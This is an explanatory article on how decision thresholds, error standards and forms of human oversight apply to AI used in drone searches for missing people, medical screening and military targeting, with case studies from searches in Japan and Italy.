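# Human oversight and acceptable error for AI in search and rescue, clinical diagnosis and autonomous weapons

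## Error rates, thresholds and forms of human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check an AI system's output and step in when it is wrong. Acceptable error is the amount of wrong output that those responsible for the system will tolerate. Both matter most where a mistake can kill. Rescue teams run image-recognition software over drone photographs to find missing people. Hospitals and screening programmes use AI to read mammograms, eye photographs and other scans. Armed forces use it to pick out targets, either through decision-support systems, which recommend targets and leave the attack to a person, or through autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In each setting, the software goes through a very large number of images or signals, nearly all of them of no interest, and flags a few.

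### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A system makes a miss, or false negative, when it fails to flag something that is there, and a false alarm, or false positive, when it flags something that is not there. Search software makes a miss if it passes over a photograph with an injured hiker in it, and a false alarm if it marks a red rock as a jacket. In screening, a miss is an overlooked tumour and a false alarm is a healthy patient called back for tests. In targeting, a false alarm can be a civilian marked as a fighter.

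Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Developers can trade one against the other by moving the decision threshold, the level of confidence above which a system raises an alarm or someone acts on its output. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

How far to trust an alarm depends on the base rate as well as on sensitivity and specificity. The base rate is how common real cases are among everything the system examines. Suppose a drone survey produces 100,000 images and 100 of them show a person. Software with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of those 100 and misses 10. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 images, which makes 999 false alarms. The searchers therefore receive 1,089 alarms, of which about 8% are right.

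On terrain where more of the images show a person, a larger share of the same software's alarms would be correct. If 1,000 of the 100,000 images showed a person, it would flag 900 of them and raise 990 false alarms, so nearly half its alarms would be correct. If only 10 images showed a person, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

Accuracy, the share of all images that the software sorts correctly, doesn't show this. In the original example accuracy is just under 99%, and a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of accuracy in medicine because the measure gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight and relies on the assumption that the mix of cases in use will match the mix in the test.

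### When to act on an alarm

If one alarm in twelve is right, should anyone act on it? That depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is right. Acting on it risks a false alarm, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Ignoring it risks a miss, so the expected cost of ignoring it is p × C(miss). Acting is the better choice when the former is smaller than the latter, and rearranging gives the rule:

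act when p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

The costs here are the extra costs compared with making the right choice. Flores and colleagues trace the clinical use of this reasoning to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, and the rule also appears in quite different life-and-death decisions. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to donated kidneys, where software predicts whether to keep an organ in the normal allocation sequence or route it outside. If the cost of a false alarm is 1 and the cost of a miss is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. The study also fixed in advance a range of other miss costs, from 0.1 to 9, over which the threshold falls from 91% to 10%.

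The costs in the following table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The table is meant only to show how far the threshold moves when the costs change.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act when the alarm is more likely right than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send searchers to a spot | 1 | 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| Recall a patient after screening | 1 | 50 | about 2% |
| Attack a target | 50 | 1 | about 98% |

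An alarm with an 8% chance of being right would justify a search visit or a patient recall, but would fall far short of justifying an attack. With these weights, searchers should visit only the 1,089 flagged spots, since an unflagged image has only about a 0.01% chance of showing a person. If a miss were given a weight of 10,000 instead, even the unflagged spots would be just worth a visit, and the software would no longer change what anyone does. A team with two days and one helicopter would run out of capacity long before visiting them all. The rule treats each alarm separately, so it doesn't count the harm done when visiting one place means not visiting another.

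The ratio can differ a good deal between decisions in the same setting. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton compares skin cancer with breast cancer. Shaving off a harmless mole for a biopsy is a minor nuisance, so it may be best to do it whenever either the doctor or the machine suspects cancer, even though this raises the total number of errors. A breast biopsy is more invasive, painful and costly, so false alarms weigh more in mammography. In war, a crew that may have seconds before a missile hits it faces a different ratio from a planner choosing among buildings. The alarm's place in the chain of decisions also matters. People can follow a search visit or a recall with more checks, but an attack is final. That difference explains part of the gap between 2% and 98%.

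The rule depends on two assumptions. The first is that the harms can be measured on a common scale. It is already hard to weigh a wasted afternoon against a life, and weighing a bystander's death against a military advantage takes a moral and legal judgement that the formula can only use as an input. Whoever sets the ratio is stating a risk tolerance, which is how much expected harm, and of which kind, those responsible will accept in return for a benefit.

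The other assumption is that the probabilities are well calibrated, so that about one in ten of the alarms given a 10% chance proves right. Flores and colleagues point out that a system need not be calibrated everywhere, as long as cases scored above the chosen threshold have true probabilities above it and cases scored below have true probabilities below it. But a change in the base rate can break even this weaker condition. Developers of medical software often train it on data with an artificially high share of sick patients. Suppose half the training images for the drone software showed a person, but only one in a thousand does in the field. If people and rocks look the same in the field as in training, one can correct a score by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. A score of 90% then falls to just under 1%, and a score of 99% to about 9%, so a searcher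 who trusted the raw scores would overestimate the chance of a person by a factor of ten or more.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured the effect of bad calibration in a much more modest task, where software sorts short commands and either acts on them or passes them to a person for review. If a wrong action is as bad as ten reviews, the software should act only when it is at least 90% sure. With this threshold, one well-calibrated model had an average loss equivalent to 0.248 reviews per item, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to past data. A badly calibrated model had a loss of 0.99, about the same as reviewing everything by hand, and a standard correction reduced it only to 0.79. When a wrong action was as bad as a hundred reviews, fitting the threshold to past data could make results worse, because the fit depended on a handful of errors.

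That last finding matters for search and for attack, where the thresholds are most extreme. To be 95% confident that alarms of a given strength are wrong less than 2% of the time, testers would need to see about 150 in a row without an error, under the conditions in which the system will operate. Armed forces rarely have such a record for a new battlefield.

*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) includes human review in the calculation, sending a case to a person only when the loss from review is smaller than the expected loss from letting the machine decide. If a review counts as a loss of 1, a false alarm as 10 and a miss as 50, the machine should dismiss cases with less than a 2% probability of being positive, act on those above 90% and send the rest to a person. The proof assumes that the reviewer makes no errors. People who check machines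 do make errors, in part through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and these errors narrow the range of probabilities in which review is worthwhile.

### Standards of acceptable error

Even a well-placed threshold leaves some errors, and someone has to decide whether they are tolerable. Regulators use three main standards: a fixed limit, performance no worse than a competent human's, and risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

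The best-known fixed limit comes from aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per working hour, or about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous operation. Test flights could not demonstrate so low a rate, so certifiers also control how engineers write and document the software. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, observe that no major AI framework has an equivalent limit. The European Union's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe's AI convention all call for safe systems but give no number for acceptable risk. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority should set the acceptable probability of failure, which they regard as a value judgement, and that engineers should then test statistically whether a system stays under it. Their test feeds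 the system small random variations of its inputs and estimates how often these produce a wrong answer. It does not cover deliberate deception, so passing it would account for only some of the conditions a weapon meets in use.

Whether a system meets a fixed limit also depends heavily on what is counted. The drone software above exactly meets a limit of 1% false alarms if the limit applies to images without a person in them, but eleven of every twelve alarms it raises are false.

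Using human performance as the standard avoids the need to set a numerical threshold. European transport regulation has a version of this standard called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. Britain applies another version to self-driving vehicles. The government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* sets the minimum at the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than that of the average driver, because the average includes tired and drunk drivers.

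It is difficult to choose which human performance to compare a machine with. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* criticises judging clinical AI mainly by clinicians' past performance, often in other circumstances, because that record may be a poor guide to new situations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that baselines shift, so total risk can rise unnoticed if developers keep measuring new systems against whatever is current. Error rates also don't show who is affected. A doctor and a machine may each be right about 90% of moles but wrong about different patients, and a machine that makes fewer errors overall may still misdiagnose patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly. Both ethicists and the public are divided on whether "no worse than a human" is a strict enough standard for machines at all.

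"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from British safety law. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains it in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The definition goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of a hazard must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure goes ahead if its benefits exceed its costs, but ALARP can require a measure even when its costs exceed its benefits. The larger the risk, the greater that excess can be. HSE gives the extreme examples of spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, which it considers plainly disproportionate, and spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people,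 which it considers clearly justified. HSE also acknowledges that people can still come to harm when a risk is ALARP.

In the drone example, manually reviewing the 98,911 unflagged images at 30 seconds each would take more than 800 hours and might find ten more that show a person. Whether that effort is grossly disproportionate depends on how many volunteers are available and how long the missing person can survive. ALARP sets no numerical threshold, which makes it flexible but also makes it hard to know in advance whether one has complied.

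The standards can work together, with fixed limits setting the outer bounds and judgement deciding the cases between them. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, describes three regions of risk. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and one below a lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, people may take a risk only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

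British defence policy on AI avoids numbers. The Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), provides no scale of dependability. It requires confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it" and leaves the officials who own the risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate. This works only if those officials can say what the evidence would have to show, which the directive does not specify.

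*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes HSE staff, uses ALARP reasoning to choose between human and machine checking of X-ray images of welds. On 246 test images, the software passed 9 defective welds as sound, 2 of them cracked, and flagged 5 sound ones. The study compared the expected costs of a human inspector at £350 an image, the software alone, and a hybrid in which the inspector sees only the welds that the software marks as seriously defective. The best choice depended on the base rate of defects. If all the defects were cracks, the hybrid had the lowest expected cost once more than 87.2% of welds were sound. If they were all porosity (small gas pockets, which are less dangerous), the threshold was 82.4%. This study, too, assumes that the inspector never makes mistakes. Di Francesco and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic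 and chose it to give the software the hardest possible comparison.

### Forms of human oversight

Oversight of individual decisions takes two forms. Under human approval, the person is "in the loop", and nothing happens until they agree. Under human supervision, the person is "on the loop", and the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. In system-level oversight, people use testing, audit and monitoring to check the system's performance over many cases instead of checking each decision.

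Reviewing individual alarms and testing the system as a whole catch different errors. A searcher who approves or rejects each of the 1,089 drone alarms can remove the false ones in about nine hours, at 30 seconds each. The ten misses are in unflagged images, which nobody opens, so reviewing alarms cannot catch them. A spot check would help little, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged images would contain a miss only about one time in ten. To find out how often the software misses people, auditors have to test it on images for which they already know the answer.

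In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law to explain how these forms of oversight fit together. They define oversight as deliberate activity in which named people monitor a system and intervene in it, and they consider it effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three layers, one real-time and two system-level. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do damage, and includes both approval and supervision. Systemic oversight examines results in aggregate and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

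Their running example is software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. A radiologist who sees that the software is wrong about a patient overrides it and corrects the report. If the radiologist notices a pattern of such errors and reports it, a safety officer can study the figures, and the clinical lead can suspend the software for the affected type of case. Much of the value comes from passing reports of errors from one layer to the next, because suspending a faulty tool helps all later patients, not only the one whose report was corrected.

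Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a detection task in its own right, so the overseer too can miss errors and raise false alarms. They name three conditions for doing it well:

- The relevant information must be available in time, for example a trustworthy confidence score or a warning that the present case is unlike the training data.
- The overseer must be able to notice it, which a cluttered screen or a long uneventful shift can prevent.
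- The overseer must interpret it correctly.

To intervene, an overseer needs the capability to act, which includes authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention must be feasible with the time and means available. A supervisor with a stop button but only two seconds to understand the situation has the authority to intervene but not enough time.

The framework consists of an argument and a template for documenting who oversees what. Its developers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it exposed gaps, such as two overseers in a hiring process who might each leave a problem to the other. They did not measure whether organisations that use it make fewer errors. They acknowledge that people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods and lose skills when a machine does the work for them, and that organisations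 can blame them for failures they had no means to prevent. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also warns that having an overseer can lead people to expect, without good reason, that a system will perform reliably.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, start instead from the level of risk. They rate a system's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. The second rating takes into account the severity and probability of harm and how easily someone could detect the error in time. A matrix combines the two ratings, with equal weight, into a level of risk. Two high ratings make a system high-risk, and a high and a medium rating make it medium-high. Two medium ratings, or a high and a low, make it medium-risk. A medium and a low rating make it low-medium, and two low ratings make it low-risk.

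High-risk uses call for "human in command", where people keep primary authority and the system only supports their decisions. Medium and medium-high risk uses call for human approval, and lower-risk uses call for human supervision. Automated appointment scheduling in a clinic needs only supervision because it has medium influence and low consequence. Software that predicts which students will fail needs approval from a teacher or counsellor.

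The matrix is quick to use and requires an organisation to state how much it relies on a system, but its categories are loose. Medium risk falls under both approval and supervision, and Kandikatla and Radeljić place bank lending under human approval in one passage and human command in another. More seriously, the matrix does not distinguish false alarms from misses. A drone search and an air strike can both rate as high influence and high consequence, and so receive the same oversight, although the illustrative costs above justify a search at 0.1% and a strike only at 98%.

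The level of risk also does not show whether a person can provide the oversight required. Kandikatla and Radeljić would have a human confirm or command a self-driving car's collision avoidance, because a mistake there could kill. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton uses emergency braking as an example of the opposite arrangement, in which the machine acts and a human may override it, because even a short delay is dangerous. The feasibility condition of Gaube and colleagues supports the law firm's position, since a driver cannot approve a braking manoeuvre that has to begin at once. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that review can cause harmful delay in emergencies, but their matrix does not include time as a factor.

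## Drone searches for missing people in Japan and Italy

Rescuers have used image-recognition software in only a few real searches. Murphy and Manzini, of the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR) in Texas, knew of three when they wrote *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023). The software located the missing person in only one of them, in Poland in 2021. CRASAR took part in one of the other two, the 2023 search for Patricia Wu-Murad in Japan, and Murphy and Manzini published enough detail about it to follow the images from the drones to the searchers on the ground. In 2025, software helped Italian rescuers find the body of a climber, Nicola Ivaldo.

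### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, disappeared on 10 April 2023 on an 11-mile mountainous stretch of trail in southern Nara. Local authorities searched for three days with police officers, helicopters and dogs, but decided against drones because of the dense tree cover. They stopped on 13 April, when her chance of survival was negligible. Her family then brought in private teams from the United States, whose drones collected 98.9 GB of photographs and video between 23 April and 15 May. The teams searched the imagery by eye and with Loc8, a commercial program that picks out unusual colours, and found no sign of her. On 3 May the family asked CRASAR to help.

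The imagery consisted of 128 photographs and 243 videos. Manzini and Murphy (2023) report in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* that the CRASAR team took two frames from each second of video, which gave 18,759 images in all. These were too many to inspect by hand, so the team tried two ways of reducing the number.

The first was a colour-anomaly method, which marks pixels whose colour is statistically unusual for their image and has no model of what a person looks like. Almost every image has some of these pixels, so the team grouped them into clusters, dropped the small clusters, and discarded images with no clusters left or more than four. This left 5,234 images, or 28% of the total. People looked at all of them and passed none to the searchers. The rules saved a lot of work but may also have caused misses. If a person lay among scattered litter, for example, the image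 might have had five clusters, and nobody on the team would have opened it.

The second method was a neural network detector that the team trained on HERIDAL, a public collection of aerial photographs from mountain search exercises. A first version, run in a hurry, flagged 1,522 images at a decision threshold of 50% confidence. A second version, with about twice as much training, flagged 1,377 images at 60% confidence. The team reviewed all the flagged images by hand and passed four to the searchers. None of the four appears to show a person, but each contains something odd that the reviewers could not immediately explain. The family ended the private search on 30 May, and Wu-Murad was still missing when Manzini and Murphy published their account.

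The second version left 17,382 images unflagged, and any of them could have shown the missing person. It is also possible that no image showed her. Murphy and Manzini think, based on the recorded flight positions, that the drones covered only a small part of the area, much of which is steep cliff.

### Why the benchmark score was misleading

The team tested the detector on HERIDAL's own test images only after the search had ended. The second version had an average precision of 91.5, statistically equal to the best published result. Average precision summarises what share of a detector's alarms are right as its threshold is lowered to find more people, and a perfect score is 100. At a threshold of 50%, the detector found 91% of the people in the test images, and 83% of its alarms were right. On the images from Nara, the same detector often labelled rocks, bushes and tree limbs as people, and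 it routinely missed members of the search team.

The base rate is part of the explanation. HERIDAL's test set has 337 people in 101 images. In Nara, few if any of the 18,759 images showed the missing woman, so nearly all the alarms had to be either false or detections of the searchers.

The detector missed searchers who were in plain view, which the base rate does not explain. Manzini and Murphy blame the training images. People in the public collections often wear bright, clean clothes, stand in the open or on trails, and sometimes hold the controller of the drone photographing them. Missing people tend to seek shelter, and rescuers often find them covered in mud. HERIDAL's photographs were taken from above, and the people in them fill a box about 64 pixels square on average. The teams in Nara flew at many heights, filmed sideways below the treetops and recorded mostly video, which usually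 has a lower resolution than still photographs. A detector trained on people at one size and angle may not recognise them at others.

The HERIDAL benchmark may also be easier than it looks. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, found that 66 of the 103 test images in one modified release were exact copies of training images. They make no claim about other releases, and there is no evidence that the CRASAR team used this one, but a buyer comparing published scores would need to ask which release each score is based on.

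Murphy and Manzini recommend that drone teams take still photographs straight down, from a constant height and in a grid that covers the whole area. This would suit existing detectors but work less well in dense forest, where a camera pointing straight down captures mostly treetops. That is why the teams in Nara had flown low and sideways. The problem did not arise in the Polish rescue because the missing hiker was upright in an open area.

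### The search for Nicola Ivaldo

Ivaldo, an orthopaedic surgeon and experienced mountaineer, disappeared on 14 September 2024 while hiking alone on Monviso, a peak in the Italian Alps. Italy's mountain rescue service, CNSAS, resumed the search with drones in July 2025 to recover his body. According to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*, the service had spent a year and a half working with the civil aviation agency to improve software that recognises colours and shapes. The drones took more than 2,600 photographs, which the software checked in hours rather than the weeks or months people would have needed.

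The software marked dozens of anomalies. Rescuers who knew the route Ivaldo had probably taken narrowed these down, and a second drone flight confirmed the find. If the software marked 50 anomalies, only 2% of its alarms were right, compared with 8% in the previous section's drone example. This did not matter much, because rescuers could check a promising spot with a short flight and nobody's survival depended on the order of the checks.

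The rescuers also knew the climber's likely route, information the software lacked. An odd patch of colour below that route is more likely to be a climber than the same patch on a slope he had no reason to cross, so the anomalies they checked first had a better chance of being him. This can go wrong if the climber has left the expected route, because rescuers would then check his location last.

One find does not show how often the software misses people. To estimate that, CNSAS would have to count the photographs in which Ivaldo was visible but the software did not flag him, and include searches that found nobody.

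### Probability of detection

When a search finds no one, planners need to judge how likely it is that the person is not in the area. They use the probability of detection, which is the chance that a search will find the person if the person is there. It is the sensitivity of the whole search, including the flight, the camera, the software and the people who look at the screen.

Planners combine it with a map of where the person is likely to be. Nilsen's *Norwegian Police Drone Search Techniques in SAR Operations* describes how the Norwegian police do this using a database of more than 50,000 search and rescue incidents, which shows how far from the last known position people of a given kind are usually found. An inner circle on the map contains 25% of such cases and an outer circle 75%. Searchers start near the centre, then follow paths and streams and check cabins and campsites before they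 widen the area.

Suppose that a sector has a probability p of holding the person, and that a search with a probability of detection d finds nothing. The probability that the person is there after all is then

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

With p at 50% and d at 80%, the result is 0.1 / 0.6, or 17%. With d at 20%, it is 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%. Finding nothing is strong evidence that the person is elsewhere only if the search was thorough.

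The next table adds two more sectors, with illustrative starting probabilities of 30% and 20%. Searchers have covered only sector A and found nobody.

| Sector | Before the search | After, if detection in A was 80% | After, if detection in A was 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 17% | 44% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 33% |
| C | 20% | 33% | 22% |

A coordinator who believes that detection was 80% will send the teams to B and then C before returning to A. If detection was really 20%, the missing person is still most likely to be in A, and the coordinator has moved the search away from there because of the overstated figure. Moving on could still be sensible if B were open ground, where a search works much better, but the coordinator would need accurate figures for both sectors to judge that.

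A person who reviews every alarm cannot catch the system's misses, because a miss triggers no alarm. The coordinator then marks the sector as searched, and the error affects every later decision about where to look.

Using a benchmark score as the probability of detection makes the problem worse. A benchmark counts only people who were visible enough for someone to label. In a real search, the person must first appear in an image, then the software must flag the image, and then the reviewer must recognise what it shows. If the chances of these steps are, say, 50%, 80% and 90%, the probability of detection is 36%. There is then still a 39% chance that the person is in sector A, compared with 17% if the software's 80% is used as the probability of detection.

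A German manhunt shows how much depends on the first of those steps. After a family was murdered in the village of Weitefeld in April 2025, a research aircraft photographed the forest into which police believed the suspect had fled. Amala Arokia Nathan, Gessner and colleagues (2026) report in *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* that 160 volunteers reviewed 10,659 images, aided by software that marked unusual colours. The volunteers reported 405 findings. Police judged 238 relevant and checked them all on the ground, but none led to the suspect. In August his body was found in a field about 200 metres from where the flight plan ended. He had died in an underground water pipe nearby, and heavy rain later washed his body out. Neither the reviewers nor the software could have found him in the photographs, because he was underground and outside the area they covered.

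Searchers can raise the probability of detection by covering the same ground again. If each pass has a 20% chance of detecting a person who is there, and the passes fail independently, seven failed passes lower the probability that the person is in sector A to about 17%. But passes often fail for the same reason, such as a tree that hides the person from one side. The Norwegian police therefore fly over dense vegetation two to four times from different directions, with the camera tilted so that it photographs each point from a range of angles. Rerunning the same detector on the same photographs does not raise the probability of detection.

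In 2023, the first full year of these methods, Norwegian police drones found 63 people, or 0.88 per pilot, compared with 0.11 per pilot per year during the earlier trial. Nilsen calls this evidence anecdotal because the police had also acquired better thermal cameras, selected pilots by aptitude and begun flying drones beyond the pilot's sight. He acknowledges that nobody has properly measured the probability of detection across different terrains and temperatures.

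At least the software's part can be measured in the field. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) used a detector's sensitivity from an initial experiment to predict how a search would progress, then compared the prediction with the people the detector found. On the first flight of the first mission, the two rose at a similar rate. The third mission produced only seven labelled sightings, too few to analyse. In Nara, the detector overlooked searchers who were certainly in the images. By counting how many searchers it flagged, the coordinators could have roughly estimated its local sensitivity, though the estimate would probably have been too high because searchers are easier to see than someone lying under a tree.

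### Tests in poor light and new terrain

Several tests from 2026 indicate that a detector's sensitivity can fall sharply outside the conditions of its benchmark. For the largest, *ForestPersons*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 96,482 images of people standing, sitting and lying under forest canopy, taken from about the height at which a very small drone would fly between the trees. They then tested detectors trained on existing collections. One trained on HERIDAL had an average precision of 70.8 on HERIDAL's own test images and 0.3 on the forest images. For a detector trained on SARD, a collection of drone video with actors playing lost or injured people, the score fell from 90.8 to 7.8.

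The viewpoint changed from high above to eye level as the vegetation changed, so the test does not show how much of the fall is due to the leaves. The score of a detector trained on everyday photographs taken from the ground fell only from 82.5 to 66.9, which suggests that the angle has a large effect. In the Nara search, where part of the footage came from below the treetops, either the leaves or the angle would have been enough to make detection worse.

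Darkness may be even worse. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) altered the HERIDAL and SARD test images to imitate smoke, dust, flood water, rain, blur and low light, then tested three detectors of different designs. They set each detector's decision threshold on clear images and kept it fixed, as a team in the field would have to. In clear conditions, the detectors found between 75% and 89% of the people. With a third of the light, the best detector found 45% of the people in HERIDAL, while the other two found 5% and none. With about 1/22 of the light, roughly a dim dusk, all three found nobody in either dataset.

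This small study from a Texas high school used simulated darkness. The result held when the pair retrained one detector twice from different starting points, and lowering the threshold would not have fixed the problem. They also ran one detector on 300 real night photographs, where it found 2 of 759 people. However, the photographs showed lit city streets and the pair had no daytime comparison, so some of the misses may have come from the unfamiliar setting. Retraining on moderately darkened images raised sensitivity at the darkest level to between 6% and 19%, but the retrained detector found only 4 people in the real photographs.

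Vinaykumar and Kamasani stress that the software gives no sign of this failure. Its output is the same for a dark image in which it cannot detect anyone as for an image of empty ground. They recommend publishing sensitivity separately for each condition and not relying on a detector in conditions where it misses almost everyone. This would be easy to do for darkness, since a drone can measure the light. Glare from water instead gives the reviewer many more false alarms, raising the number from 33 to 655 in one test.

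A threshold set at one location can also be wrong for another. Venkat and Anjali set a standard detector's threshold at one mountain site to limit false alarms to a chosen number per image. At other sites it raised 1.7 to 3.4 times as many. They then filmed one person from a drone at a site that was new to the software. When the person walked on pale gravel wearing red, the best configuration ranked them among its 16 strongest candidates in 92% of the images taken from 117 metres up. When the person kept still in ordinary earth-coloured clothes, no configuration did so in more than 7.5% of the images from 60 metres or higher. When the person kept still in a bright vest, they were often among the candidates again at 60 and 90 metres.

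The two researchers work for the company that funded the study, although they report that a standard detector was more accurate than their own. The field test covered one site on two days, and height, pose, clothing and cover all changed together, so it cannot give a reliable detection rate for still people. However, its results agree with what Manzini and Murphy saw in Japan, and many searches are for a still person in dull clothes.

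Newer detectors accept a written request, such as "person, hat, bag", so searchers can also look for belongings. The wording of the request is another source of misses. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, found that three of the four detectors they tested could find a person under one request and miss the same person under another. One scored 48.6 for finding people when the request was for a person alone and 58.7 when it also mentioned gloves, a difference an operator would have no reason to expect.

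Thermal cameras can help where searching by colour fails. Venkat and Anjali point to a 2021 system that combines thermal images taken along a flight path so that the leaves blur away. It found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments. It flew at a height of about 35 metres and a speed of one metre per second, and eight flights covered about six hectares, while the priority zone at Weitefeld was more than 150 times as large. Thermal cameras also only work if the body is warmer than its surroundings, so they would not have helped find Ivaldo ten months after he vanished.

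### Two thresholds before calling the operator

With a single confidence threshold, a search team has to choose between many misses and many false alarms. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated search in which one operator supervises six drones, each with two thresholds. When the detector's confidence exceeds the higher threshold, the drone stops, alerts the operator and waits for a decision. When it exceeds only the lower one, the drone scans further around the object and sends a temporary alert, which the operator may look at or ignore. If the closer scan raises the confidence above the higher threshold, the drone stops and waits as before. Otherwise, it dismisses the object and flies on.

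The reasoning follows from the threshold formula in the previous section. A second look takes a little flying time, which uses fewer resources than an operator's attention and far fewer than a ground team, so a lower probability is enough to justify it. The rescuers on Monviso did much the same by hand when they sent a drone back. A second look from a new angle can also provide information missing from the first image.

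The study did not compare the two thresholds with a single threshold, so it does not show how much they help. Its forty participants, mostly technology workers and computer science students, tested a different feature, software that advises the operator what to do next. With this advice, they found 20% more targets and the drones scanned 26% more of the area.

The team simulated variations on the recorded searches of eight operators, including some in which both thresholds were raised or lowered halfway through. Raising them led to the most finds for five operators, and leaving them alone was best for the other three. Lowering them was best for none, because the extra alarms would have used up time that the operators needed for the alarms they already had.

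That result may not apply to a search like the one in Nara. The simulated town held 18 to 20 targets and the operator had 20 minutes, so a minute spent on a false alarm could mean missing a target elsewhere. When only one person is missing and the search lasts for weeks, dismissing the one correct alarm means the search fails, so lower thresholds make more sense.

Human oversight in this design also depends on the strength of the alarm. Strong alarms need human approval, but the drone dismisses a weak alarm if it expires before the operator sees it. If the object was the missing person, the search has missed them, so a coordinator would have to account for these dismissals when estimating the probability of detection. A team could also save the dismissed images and review them after the flight, when the operator has more time.

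## Ethical guidance for rescue robots and error limits in casualty triage

Rescue teams that let a machine dismiss some alarms without human review can consult a small body of ethical guidance. The guidance covers privacy and fairness at length but sets no limit on how many people a system may miss. Trauma medicine has long had such limits for triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency, and robots are now being built to help with it.

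### Guidance for rescue robots and drones

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Supporting value sensitivity in the humanitarian use of drones*, offer a framework for aid organisations deciding whether to start a drone project. They began with a literature review and two interview studies, one in Nepal, where an aid organisation had mapped unstable ground after the 2015 earthquake, and one in Malawi, where drones carried medical supplies to two islands. They also compared six existing guidance documents and found that none covered more than 20 of the 27 ethical concerns in the literature. Researchers, aid workers and people from the drone industry then commented on drafts and tested one on invented emergencies. The finished framework's five values are to optimise benefit and minimise harm, safeguard justice, respect autonomy, follow regulations and promote humanitarian principles. It also includes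 a series of questions to answer before flying and suggests support such as an ethics adviser.

Dhara and Radianti, in *Ethical and Safety Concerns for UAV-Assisted Data Collection for Disaster Management*, consider a narrower case, drones that restore phone coverage and collect sensor readings after a landslide. The drones existed only in a simulation. They presented the paper in May 2025 at ISCRAM, a conference on information systems for crisis response. They took five principles from earlier work on healthcare drones: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability (people can understand how a system reaches its decisions). Four experts listed concerns under each principle for the periods before, during and after a disaster. Dhara and Radianti acknowledge that the list mostly reflects the views of technologists, since three of the experts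 were drone specialists and only one worked in emergency management.

*Ethical concerns in rescue robotics* (Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have discussed without grading the quality of their work. The search returned 429 entries, of which only six met the review's criteria. Seven concerns recurred: fairness, excessive expectations, the replacement of workers, privacy, responsibility, safety and trust. Most of the six papers rely on simulations or imagined scenarios, so the review is weak evidence of how often these problems occur in real rescues.

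None of this work specifies which decisions need human approval. Dhara and Radianti interpret autonomy partly as keeping people in control of the technology and responsible for it. Their experts wanted a named person in charge of each deployment, a stored flight log, and a list of errors and harms afterwards. But under the same principle, they wanted sensors that respond automatically to unusual events. Wang and colleagues recommend that an organisation settle its responsibilities before a flight and tell staff whom to contact with an ethical question. Gaube and colleagues would call most of this systemic or compliance oversight. It can improve later missions, but it does not specify whether anyone checks a drone's output while a mission is under way. Battistuzzi and colleagues add that if a robot causes harm while acting without supervision, it may be unclear whether the operator, developer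 or manufacturer is to blame.

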